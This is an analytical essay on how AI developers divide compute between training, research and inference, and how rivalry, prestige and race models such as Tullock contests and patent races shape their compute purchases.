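A developer that wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens can save compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data. This cuts serving compute from 5.2×10²² to 2.8×10²² FLOP. The longer training adds about 0.7×10²² FLOP, so the net saving is 1.7×10²² FLOP, or 17% of the total. Heavier demand justifies a proportionally larger cut in model size. To match a 30-billion-parameter model that will serve 10 trillion tokens, the developer should train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data.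 Training then takes 29% more compute, but each served token takes 55% less, and total compute falls by 28%.

The case for smaller models is stronger when measured in money than in FLOP. For a 70-billion-parameter model serving 2 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla recipe uses 1.3% more FLOP than the best alternative. With the utilisation figures above and cheaper chips for serving, it costs 36% more.

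A developer can't shrink a model indefinitely, though. Extra data reduces only the last term of the Chinchilla formula, so with Hoffmann and colleagues' coefficients, a model less than about a tenth of the recommended size couldn't reach the same loss with any amount of data. Sardana and colleagues looked for a limit by training 47 models of up to 6 billion parameters, the smallest on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs would predict, so the savings above are probably overestimates.

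Meta was already training well above the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. It trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens (286 per parameter) and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion (almost 1,900 per parameter).

### What newer work has changed

Twenty tokens per parameter is still the reference point. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to distinguish undertrained models from those that developers overtrain on purpose. More recent work has mostly given developers further ways to save on inference.

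A developer can make inference cheaper by changing the model's architecture. Sardana and colleagues' method requires a developer to predict, before training starts, how many tokens the model will serve in its lifetime. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) criticises that requirement and adds the network's shape to the scaling law, because models with the same number of parameters can take different amounts of time to answer. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) extends the idea to features such as the network's width and grouped-query attention, which reduces the memory that inference needs. If an architecture makes a model cheaper to run at the same quality, the developer should choose it regardless of demand.

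Another change concerns models that get several attempts at a problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it will solve it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A small model can make more attempts with the same compute. Suppose it solves a problem on 5% of attempts and gets 27 attempts, while a model about 12 times larger succeeds on 20% and gets two. The small model would then solve the problem 75% of the time, compared with 36% for the large one.

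In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) built this into the scaling law and tested it on 106 models. They fixed the training compute and the inference compute per problem, then let smaller models make more attempts. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the best heavily overtrained model (37 million parameters, about 3,100 training tokens per parameter) scored 49.9%, and the best Chinchilla-style model (455 million parameters, about 21 tokens per parameter) scored 27.3%. Overtrained models also did better on the other seven tasks, and they still did better after further training on question-answering tasks.

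This is good evidence about very small models. All 106 had fewer than a billion parameters, and some of the winning scores were tiny, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on a set of school science questions. The measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, without counting the work of finding out which one. That suits programming problems with automatic tests, but not requests for legal advice.

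Roberts and colleagues also overstate how far commercial models have gone in this direction. They say Llama 2 7B has about 290 times the recommended ratio of data to parameters, but 290 is the ratio itself, which is about 14 times the recommended one.

Hardware has also changed the calculation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that capacity for agentic inference, the kind AI agents use, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Counting only FLOP would substantially understate the growth because the estimate also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which often limit inference more than arithmetic does.

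### Training more or reasoning longer

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can improve the answers by letting the chain run longer. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) describes a shift from scaling up pre-training to scaling up inference, and distinguishes inference that improves answers for outside users from inference used in a developer's training programme. Inference used in training counts as research compute, so the inference side of the trade-off here includes only inference for outside users.

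Epoch AI's 2023 *Trading off compute in training and inference* estimated how far a developer could use several methods to trade training compute against inference compute while keeping performance constant. The analysis excluded trades at rates worse than about 6 to 1.

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16-fold | 5-fold |
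| Pruning (removing less important parameters) | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
| Searching through possible moves in a game | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Repeated attempts, answers expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Repeated attempts, answers cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

The first two techniques reduce inference compute by using more training compute, and the others do the reverse. Chain-of-thought reasoning has become one of the most important techniques, but it has no row because Epoch AI couldn't quantify it. Combining techniques usually saves less than the sum of their separate savings. Epoch AI expected combinations to save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, and gave a rough rule that reducing compute on one side by a factor of ten requires increasing it on the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

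### The equal-spending argument

Suppose a developer spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If it can cut inference tenfold by training with ten times the compute, it will spend 10 on each and get the same performance with 20 units instead of 101. Epoch AI uses this example to argue that developers should spend similar amounts on training and inference.

The general result takes only a little algebra. Let T be training compute, I inference compute, and suppose that

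quality = Tᵃ × Iᵇ

A 1% increase in T raises quality by about a%, and a 1% increase in I raises it by about b%. A developer that increases training by 1% can therefore reduce inference by a/b% without losing quality. The extra training costs 0.01 × T and the reduction saves 0.01 × (a/b) × I. Switching compute towards training pays as long as the saving is larger than the cost, and switching the other way pays when it is smaller. The cheapest mix is where the two are equal:

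T/I = a/b

If the exponents are equal, the developer should spend the same amount on training and inference. If training's exponent is twice inference's (a = 2b), training should get two-thirds of the budget. Epoch AI checks that case with a budget of 300 units. Starting from 150 each, the developer can increase training by 26%, cut inference by 37%, and get the same quality for 283 units. Starting from 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same change would raise total spending to 315 units.

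The same algebra works if T and I are measured in dollars. If the price of inference halved, the developer would buy twice as much of it, and inference's share of spending wouldn't change.

Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, from 2025, models the output of an AI system as proportional to I × Tᶜ, where I is inference compute and T is training compute. I has an exponent of 1 because twice the inference compute runs twice as many copies of the model. Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At c = 1, half the compute should go to training. The share is a third at c = 0.5 and two-thirds at c = 2. Output also grows faster than total compute, because training a better model improves every copy. With c = 1, doubling both T and I gives four times the output, so a larger developer gets more output per unit of compute, even before accounting for competition.

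The estimate of c assumes that a tenfold cut in either training or inference compute requires exactly ten times as much of the other. The 2023 rule said "somewhat more than" tenfold, but Epoch AI dropped that qualifier for simplicity. Restoring it turns the single best split into a range. For example, if a tenfold cut in either one requires about thirty times as much of the other, a developer that uses anywhere from 40 to 60% of its compute for training can't reduce its total by shifting compute between the two.

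A developer that misses the best split by a moderate amount also wastes little compute. With equal exponents, a developer that uses three times as much compute for training as for inference needs only 15% more in total than the best split would need for the same quality. At 100 to 1, it needs five times as much. The argument is therefore much more useful for ruling out extreme splits than for predicting whether a developer will use 45% or 70% of its compute for training.

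### Where equal spending fails

Epoch AI thinks that if its conclusion is wrong, the most likely reason is that training and inference compute can be traded for each other only over a limited range. A developer that starts with 1 unit of training and 1,000 of inference would end up with about 32 of each if it could trade without limit. If it can only train a smaller model on more data, up to the limits in the table above, it gets to 16 and 200, and inference still takes 93% of the compute. The trade also has limits in the other direction, because a model can't work out an obscure fact it never learned, however long it reasons.

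The argument leaves out experiments, which seems a more serious problem. It treats training as one run that produces one model, but Denain and Wu found that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute in 2024. OpenAI spent at least $1.8 billion on inference that year. That is more than three times its spending on training if T means only final runs, but if T means all research compute, OpenAI spent almost three times as much on training as on inference.

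There is a good case for the wider definition, since experiments improve models too, but the exponent for research compute as a whole is close to a guess. Epoch AI's exchange rates come from changing how individual models are trained and run, so they don't show how much inference a developer could save with ten times as many experiments. The returns to research could be much higher or much lower than the returns to a longer training run.

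Epoch AI also assumes that the developer knows how much demand there will be, but this assumption matters little for the choice of model size. In the 13-billion-parameter example above, suppose the developer trains the smaller model because it expects demand of 2 trillion tokens. If demand is only a tenth of that, the developer will have used about 9% more compute than if it had trained the larger model. If demand is ten times what it expected, it will have used about 41% less. A developer that is unsure of demand should therefore lean towards the smaller model.

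Uncertain demand is much more dangerous when a developer decides how much compute to buy in total than when it divides that compute between training and inference. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed to paying for cloud capacity while its customers can leave at any time. If they did, Anthropic could move some of the idle chips to research, but that wouldn't bring in revenue in time to cover this year's bills.

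### Research as an investment

So far the developer has wanted to reach a given quality as cheaply as possible. It also has to decide whether the quality is worth paying for. Research compute is an investment that the developer makes before a model goes on sale and recovers from the gross profit on serving it, which means revenue minus the cost of inference. The time this takes is

months to recover the investment = research cost ÷ gross profit per month

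Sevilla and colleagues applied this reasoning to GPT-5, which was OpenAI's leading model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for individual models, so they used the revenue and costs of all its products in those four months. The figures were revised in March 2026.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference compute | $4 billion |
| Staff who run and sell the products | $1 billion |
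| Sales and marketing, without free users' compute | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | $5 billion |

Gross profit was about $2 billion, or $500 million a month. At that rate OpenAI would have needed ten months to recover the $5 billion, but a successor replaced GPT-5 after four. Other running costs also used up nearly all of the gross profit. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the operating margin before research costs was −5%, with a 90% range of −30% to 10%.

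The $5 billion estimate looks slightly too high. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including $8.3 billion on compute. They assign 35% of the total to the period from 16 April to 7 August, but that period is 31% of the year and falls mostly in the first half, when a growing company spends less. At their own growth rate of 2.3 times a year, the period's share would be 29%, or $4.3 billion, of which about $2.4 billion would be compute. The $4.3 billion is still more than twice the gross profit.

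Deciding which costs and revenues belong to GPT-5 is harder. Some of the research before August will help later models, so counting all of it as a cost of GPT-5 makes the investment look worse than it was. But OpenAI would have kept many of its customers for a while without releasing GPT-5, so counting all of OpenAI's revenue makes the investment look better. Work on GPT-5 had also begun long before April.

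Extending the period to include the first three months of GPT-5.2 brings gross profit to about $4 billion, but Sevilla and colleagues think that developing GPT-5.2 also raised the research bill to more than $7 billion. At the $700 million a month that OpenAI was earning by February 2026, it would have needed more than four further months to close the gap, while also paying for the next model.

Anthropic's results suggest that GPT-5 is a poor guide to 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its total compute spending by about $7.1 billion, according to Sacra. Its total compute spending in the second quarter was $5.6 billion. So even if Anthropic had used all of its second-quarter compute for research and all of its third-quarter compute to serve customers, it would have recovered the cost of the research compute within three months. This calculation leaves out researchers'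 pay and the cost of data, which together made up more than a third of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Sacra puts its cash flow from operations at $6.6 billion for the first nine months, compared with negative $2 billion a year earlier.

Growth explains part of the difference, because a developer pays for research at this year's scale and sells the resulting model in next year's larger market. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026, so its research cost little relative to the sales that followed.

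Growth should also affect the split. Suppose a developer expects its inference bill to triple next year, and spends as much on research now as it expects to spend next year on serving the resulting models. Research then takes 75% of this year's compute budget, even though the developer follows the equal-spending rule.

OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025 and Anthropic's 60% for research are both close to the simple rule, and OpenAI's 74% in 2024 is about what the version with growth predicts. Z.ai's 95% would require the company to expect a twentyfold rise in its inference bill, so a likelier explanation is that others pay for some of the inference on its models. The matches could also be luck, since nobody knows the exponent for research compute.

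## Economic models of a compute race

A developer with no rivals can decide how much research to do by comparing its cost with the profit the new model will bring. With rivals, that profit also depends on their research, because customers may leave for a better model. Economists analyse this as a contest, in which rivals spend to raise their chance of winning a prize and losers don't get their money back. Contest models explain why competing developers might buy more compute than they would if they decided together. They are less useful for predicting how developers would divide that compute among different uses, unless we also assume how much a lead is worth.

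### The Tullock contest

The standard version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who studied rent-seeking, meaning lobbying and other spending to capture wealth that already exists. Each of n firms chooses how much to spend, x, and its chance of winning a prize worth V equals its share of everyone's spending. If its rivals together spend Y,

expected profit = V × x/(x + Y) − x

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected prize:

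V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1

Identical firms all spend the same amount, so Y = (n − 1)x and x + Y = nx. Substituting these gives

spending per firm = V(n − 1)/n²

total spending = V(n − 1)/n

For a prize of $1,000 billion:

| Number of firms | Spending per firm | Total spending | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 billion | $500 billion | $250 billion |
| 5 | $160 billion | $800 billion | $40 billion |

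With more rivals, each firm spends less, but their total spending is a larger share of the prize's value. Most of this spending only offsets what rivals spend. If two firms each cut their spending from $250 billion to $25 billion, each would still have an even chance of winning and would be $225 billion better off. But either could then raise its chance to 84% by spending $133 billion instead, so the arrangement wouldn't last without enforcement.

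The number of firms also depends on the prize. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón assumes that firms enter until they expect to earn no more than they could elsewhere. Five firms compete for the $1,000 billion prize if the alternative is worth $40 billion, and ten if it is worth $10 billion.

Spending may also matter more or less than the basic model assumes. Corchón's general version raises each firm's spending to a power ε before calculating its share, which multiplies equilibrium spending by ε. At ε = 0.5, where luck and talent count for more, two firms spend $125 billion each. At ε = 2, their combined spending equals the whole prize. Above ε = 2, no fixed level of spending is stable, but *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) shows that an equilibrium exists in which firms choose their spending at random.

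Cheaper compute changes a firm's chance of winning more than it changes how much firms spend. If one firm pays $1 per chip-hour and its only rival pays $1.50, each spends $240 billion, but the first gets 1.5 times as much compute and a 60% chance of winning. That price gap is roughly what Epoch AI's guesses imply between Google and a developer renting from a cloud company.

### Adding prestige

Prestige, the value of being seen to lead beyond the profit from leading, adds to V in the model. In the economics of status, prestige is a positional good, meaning that its value comes from rank. If every developer doubles its compute, customers may get better models, but still only one developer can be first.

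Developers may value first place differently. With two firms, the condition for each one's best spending implies that they spend in proportion to their values, V₁ and V₂, and the solution is

firm 1's spending = V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)²

total spending = V₁V₂/(V₁ + V₂)

Suppose the commercial prize is $1,000 billion and any excess is prestige.

| Value to firm 1 | Value to firm 2 | Firm 1 spends | Firm 2 spends | Total |
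|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion | $250 billion | $250 billion | $500 billion |
| $1,500 billion | $1,000 billion | $360 billion | $240 billion | $600 billion |
| $1,500 billion | $1,500 billion | $375 billion | $375 billion | $750 billion |
| $2,000 billion | $2,000 billion | $500 billion | $500 billion | $1,000 billion |

If only firm 1 values prestige, total spending rises by $100 billion, although firm 2 spends $10 billion less. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, shows that this pattern is general. If the favourite's valuation of the prize rises, the underdog spends less, but if the underdog's valuation rises, both spend more. A firm's desire for status therefore makes its rival spend more only if that firm is the challenger.

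With five firms, prestige can push total spending above the commercial prize. If each firm values the prestige of winning at $500 billion, together they spend $1,200 billion competing for a commercial prize of $1,000 billion. Each expects to lose $40 billion in money, but takes part because it values a one-in-five chance of the prestige at $100 billion.

Prestige can also drive firms out of the race. A third firm facing two rivals that each value winning at $1,000 billion will compete only if it values winning at more than $500 billion. If prestige raises the rivals' values to $1,500 billion, the threshold rises to $750 billion. *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* (2006) finds that an additional player increases the share of the prize that firms collectively spend on competing, though any one firm may spend more or less.

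Fear of a rival's victory has the same effect on spending as prestige. If a firm's chance of winning is p and a rival's victory would cost it D, its payoff is

pV − (1 − p)D − x = p(V + D) − D − x

A firm that gains V if it wins and loses D if a rival wins will spend as if winning were worth V + D, so its spending alone can't show whether it mainly wants to win or fears losing. But a firm that fears losing still loses D if it drops out. If V and D are both $1,000 billion, two such firms each spend $500 billion and expect to end up $500 billion worse off, which is still better than quitting and losing $1,000 billion.

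Firms might also care only about doing better than their rivals. If two firms each maximised the gap between their own profit and the other's, they would spend $500 billion each, together using up the whole prize again. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Tullock Contests*, find that evolution can favour total spending above the value of the prize.

### Patent races

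In a Tullock contest, everyone spends once and nobody starts ahead. Patent-race models add time. In *Market structure and innovation* (Loury, 1979), each firm pays for its research up front and finishes at a random date, which tends to be earlier if it spent more, and the first to finish wins the prize. A firm's chance of eventually winning is its share of the industry's total rate of discovery, the same form as in the Tullock contest. Adding rivals makes each firm spend less, but the first discovery still comes sooner.

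Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, changed one assumption and reversed the result for individual firms. In their model, each firm pays a running cost until someone wins, and it spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals. With more rivals, someone else is likely to win sooner, so the firm expects to pay for less time and a high rate of spending has a lower expected cost.

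Developers buy compute under both long and short contracts. Anthropic's long leases are closer to the up-front payment in Loury's model, while its short-term compute is closer to the running cost in Lee and Wilde's. How a new competitor affects a developer's research spending could therefore depend on the developer's compute contracts.

Neither model lets a firm build up a lead, because past research doesn't affect its chance of success today. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues make the chance rise with experience. They assume that the race would be profitable for one firm but not for two that both continued to the end. A firm with any head start then wins, because both firms know it will be the first to reach the point where staying in is worthwhile, so the follower quits at once.

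The follower may stay in the race if it can leapfrog the leader, either by making an intermediate discovery first or by speeding up before the leader notices. The second seems realistic for AI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a developer's internal capabilities become visible to rivals, and start to earn profits, only after a deployment lag. In the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, a tiny lead again becomes decisive as the lag shrinks to zero.

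Other models predict how spending changes with the gap between the competitors. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the eventual winner often behaves as though it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds technological uncertainty and finds that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that both try harder as the gap closes.

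Laboratory evidence on this is mixed. In an experiment by Kassab and Xie (2025), players made the most effort when tied and the least when behind. *Racing with uncertainty*, an earlier test of the 1987 model, found that leaders invested no more than close followers, and that a widening gap didn't turn the race into a monopoly.

Uncertainty can also make firms wait. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (1999) points out that delaying an irreversible investment has value because the firm may learn more. The risk that a rival will move first reduces this value, but in one of the model's equilibria two competing firms invest later than a single firm would.

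### *Racing to the precipice*

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams give up safety, rather than money, to win. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

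A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Like prestige, enmity widens the gap between the value a team places on its own success and the value it places on a rival's.

With μ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
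|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger in every column, and the danger is always lowest when no team knows any capabilities. But adding teams can reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and μ is high, because low-capability teams take risks and one of them becomes less likely to win. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, its safety level is 0.3 at full enmity and 0.6 at half.

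Information about rivals can reduce the danger when firms can respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing a dangerous technology until they choose to stop. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes beyond a definite threshold. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they can respond to information about a close rival by cutting safety but cannot reward restraint. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster detection can do harm at intermediate levels of trust, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

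| Model | What firms know | Effect of a lead | Effect of more rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tullock contest | Each correctly anticipates the others' spending | Nobody starts ahead | Each spends less, total spending rises |
| Loury | As in the Tullock contest | Nobody can pull ahead | Each spends less, discovery comes sooner |
| Lee and Wilde | As in the Tullock contest | Nobody can pull ahead | Each spends more |
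| Fudenberg and colleagues | Rivals' progress, at once or after a lag | A tiny lead can end the race unless the follower can leapfrog | Two firms only |
| Armstrong and colleagues | No capabilities, their own, or everyone's | A larger known lead allows more safety | Usually more danger |

### What rivalry does to the split

None of these models has customers to serve while the race is on. To see how rivalry might affect the division of compute, suppose that developers compete for two prizes at once. Research compute competes for V, the value of leading with the next model. Inference compute competes for M, the profit from today's customers before the cost of compute. Let ε and δ measure how strongly compute affects the outcome of each contest. A developer with a fixed stock of chips should divide it so that another dollar's worth earns the same in either use, which for identical firms means

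research ÷ inference = εV/(δM)

This rule has the same form as the one for a developer without rivals, T/I = a/b, but it also depends on the size of the prizes. If the prizes are equal and ε = δ, research gets half the compute. Adding prestige worth half of V raises research's share to 60%. If customers then became twice as responsive to inference compute, that share would fall to 43%.

The number of rivals cancels out of the formula because another competitor changes the returns to research and inference in the same proportion. The number does matter if customers are loyal. Suppose a developer's customers never switch, so its profit from them before compute costs rises in proportion to its own inference compute. With equal prizes and ε = 1, research then gets 33% of the compute with two developers and 44% with five.

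The crucial assumption is how much a small lead is worth compared with today's customers. A winner-takes-most prize favours research because it makes V large and may make ε large too, whereas rivalry alone doesn't. V also depends on how long the lead lasts. If leading is worth $50 billion a month for 20 months, V is $1,000 billion. If rivals catch up in ten months, V halves, and research's share falls from 50% to 33% in the example with equal prizes.

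Competition for customers has two opposing effects on inference compute. In *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026), providers compete for each task by choosing how much compute the model spends on it, and users choose a provider by comparing quality with price. δ is larger when users switch easily. But competition can lower prices, which reduces M. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) treats competition as more intense when firms' products are closer substitutes. If price cuts remove most of the profit from inference, a developer might do better to move chips into research and try to build something its rivals can't match.

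Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the research share directly. Each laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize depends on when it reaches a very advanced level of AI. Faster research also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every laboratory's stake. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that three laboratories put 50% of their compute into research, so that figure is an input, not a prediction. The other cases are more informative:

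| Case | Research share |
|---|---|
| Three laboratories, timing half as important | 8% |
| Two laboratories | 11% |
| Three laboratories, starting case | 50% |
| Three laboratories, timing twice as important | 95% (the maximum) |
| Four laboratories | 95% (the maximum) |

The share is this sensitive partly because laboratories in Gan's model gain nothing from serving customers. Only the risk of catastrophe limits their research, so the model is a poor guide to how laboratories actually split their compute. The effect of adding laboratories also depends on Gan's assumption that their number doesn't change the total risk at a given research share. If each new laboratory brings its own risk, research shares can fall as more join. Gan's model does show that a forecaster who misjudges the value of arriving first by a factor of two could get much of the rest of the forecast wrong.

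A developer's ability to buy more chips also determines whether prestige takes compute away from customers. If two developers compete for two prizes of $1,000 billion each, with ε = δ = 1, each spends $250 billion on research and $250 billion on inference. If prestige is then worth an extra $500 billion to each and both can buy all the chips they want, each developer's research spending rises to $375 billion and its inference spending stays the same. If neither can get more chips, research spending rises to $300 billion and inference spending falls to $200 billion.

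That second case requires chips that can do either job. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". In the same filing, Anthropic warns that leased or dedicated infrastructure may prove poorly suited to its needs.

### Objections to the contest model

Several developers can succeed at once, but their race can still be costly, because spending depends on how much a firm can gain by outspending its rivals. Suppose the winner of a two-firm contest gets $600 billion and the loser $400 billion. Since both get at least $400 billion, they compete only for the remaining $200 billion, and each spends $50 billion, compared with $250 billion if the winner took the full $1,000 billion. But if each firm's share of a $1,000 billion market equals its share of total spending, the algebra is the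 same as for a single winner, and each still spends $250 billion.

Another objection is that the money buys chips, buildings and power connections that keep some of their value after the race. Corchón's formula can include this through c, the part of each dollar that a firm can't recover:

spending per firm = V(n − 1)/(n²c)

If firms can recover half of what they spend, two firms competing for $1,000 billion spend $500 billion each instead of $250 billion. Each still loses $250 billion, so the cost of the contest is unchanged. Lasting assets make racing less wasteful per dollar, but they also lead firms to buy more chips, which increases demand for electricity. Spending also rises if it enlarges the prize, for example because research creates products that wouldn't otherwise exist. If each dollar adds 20 cents to the prize, spending rises by 25%.

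Being able to rent out unused chips similarly encourages firms to buy more, because it limits their loss if they buy too many. This protection is weakest when firms need it most, since a fall in demand for AI would leave many of them trying to rent out chips at once, which would push rental prices down.

Renting chips to a rival can also reduce the owner's expected prize. In the contest for $1,000 billion with two firms, each extra dollar one firm spends on research reduces the other's expected prize by a dollar. With five firms, each of the other four loses 25 cents. The rent may therefore be worth much less to the owner than it looks, unless the rival uses the chips to serve customers or could have rented them elsewhere. The loss is proportional to the owner's chance of winning, so the weakest competitors should be the most willing to rent out their chips.

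## Evidence on whether rivalry and prestige drive compute decisions

Contest models show how developers would buy compute if beating a rival were worth a great deal to them. Real developers may have other reasons, such as keeping up with customer demand or wanting the prestige of having the largest cluster (a group of chips that work together). We would expect different behaviour under each explanation.

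| Explanation | What a developer would do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Buy or move compute soon after a competitor does | Letting a competitor pull ahead |
| Customer demand | Buy compute as usage and revenue grow | Buying more as growth slows |
| Prestige | Pay for visible size or rank that earns nothing | Giving up a famous site for money |

Much of the evidence is what companies say about themselves, often while they are raising money, hiring researchers or preparing to sell shares. Their actions are more informative, but outsiders can see fewer of them.

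### Executives on the risk of building too little

In September 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Fortune, 2025). He meant the risk of building too slowly if superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans) proves possible.

That reasoning depends heavily on rivals. Suppose superintelligence arrives early with probability p. If it does, a company that built too little loses $1,000 billion because a competitor builds it first. If it doesn't, a company that built too much wastes $200 billion. Building more is the better bet whenever p is above 17%. If a company without rivals would lose only $100 billion by being late, building more would be the better bet only when p is above 67%.

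Sam Altman said almost the same thing about OpenAI that November. In a statement quoted by PC Gamer, he called the risk of too little computing power "more significant and more likely than the risk of having too much". But CIOL reports that he justified this by pointing to the limits OpenAI already had to place on usage. That is an argument about customers, so the two statements support different explanations. Both men were also defending enormous spending plans, so they had good reason to describe caution as the greater danger.

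Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew the opposite conclusion. Axios' *AI's compute wars* quotes him saying that there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, because the company would go bankrupt if demand fell short. He has signalled he would rather lose some customers for a while. All three run companies in the same race, so rivalry alone can't explain why they disagree. They may expect different levels of demand, and Meta can survive a much larger mistake than Anthropic can.

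### OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's caution

In April 2026 OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". In it, OpenAI estimated Anthropic's power capacity for each year to the end of 2027 and concluded that its own lead was growing, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent the memo after Anthropic announced Mythos, a more powerful model.

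The memo is good evidence that OpenAI watches a rival's capacity closely and expects investors to care about it, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI bought chips because of Anthropic. OpenAI's capacity had already tripled in each of the two previous years, and the company was heading for a stock market listing, so it needed to present its spending as an advantage. Its stated reason for valuing the lead was also commercial. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI called compute "a product constraint" and wrote that Anthropic's caution looked "less like discipline and more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive".

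Anthropic's own behaviour is a better test. Amodei said publicly in December 2025 and February 2026 that some competitors were taking too much risk and that Anthropic was spending somewhat less. He therefore knew that others were outspending Anthropic and chose not to match them. But Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, so its cloud spending grew about as fast as OpenAI's. The two companies may have been responding to each other, or they may both have been selling into the same fast-growing market.

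When Anthropic made its largest compute commitment to date, in April 2026, its finance chief said the purpose was to keep pace with growth. A finance chief would probably give that reason even if the motive were rivalry or prestige.

Anthropic also describes a different rivalry, over the supply of compute. In its prospectus, it calls the market for compute "intensely competitive" and lists bidding against some of the world's richest technology companies as a problem, Forlini reports. Developers that compete for scarce chips have a reason to buy early even if they don't care who has the best model, because chips reserved by a rival are no longer for sale. Axios cites a warning from the analyst Dylan Patel that OpenAI was locking up the best supply and might leave Anthropic with lower-quality compute. However, a prospectus has to list serious risks, so the mention of competition in Anthropic's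 doesn't show how much it affected the company's purchases.

Mowshowitz reads another part of the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to speed up its research. If Anthropic believes that, it has a competitive reason to protect research compute even when customers are waiting.

The clearest example of a developer responding to a rival involved inference compute. When Anthropic limited usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits, according to Axios. OpenAI could do that in days with chips it already had, whereas a new data centre takes years to build. The effects of rivalry may therefore appear in how developers divide their compute well before they appear in the total.

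### Market pressure and GPT-5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that competition also affected how OpenAI divided its research compute. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each generation of GPT. Yet the final training run for GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5.

Part of the explanation is technical and would apply even to a developer with no rivals. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million.

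Competition helps explain why OpenAI didn't build an even better model by applying the new methods to one as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have required more time, experiments and high-quality training data than OpenAI had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released it.

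If Epoch AI is right, rivalry made the final training run smaller but probably not the whole project, since OpenAI's spending on research compute rose substantially in 2025 and much of it went to experiments. A forecaster who looked only at the training compute of released models could then conclude that the race was slowing down when it was intensifying.

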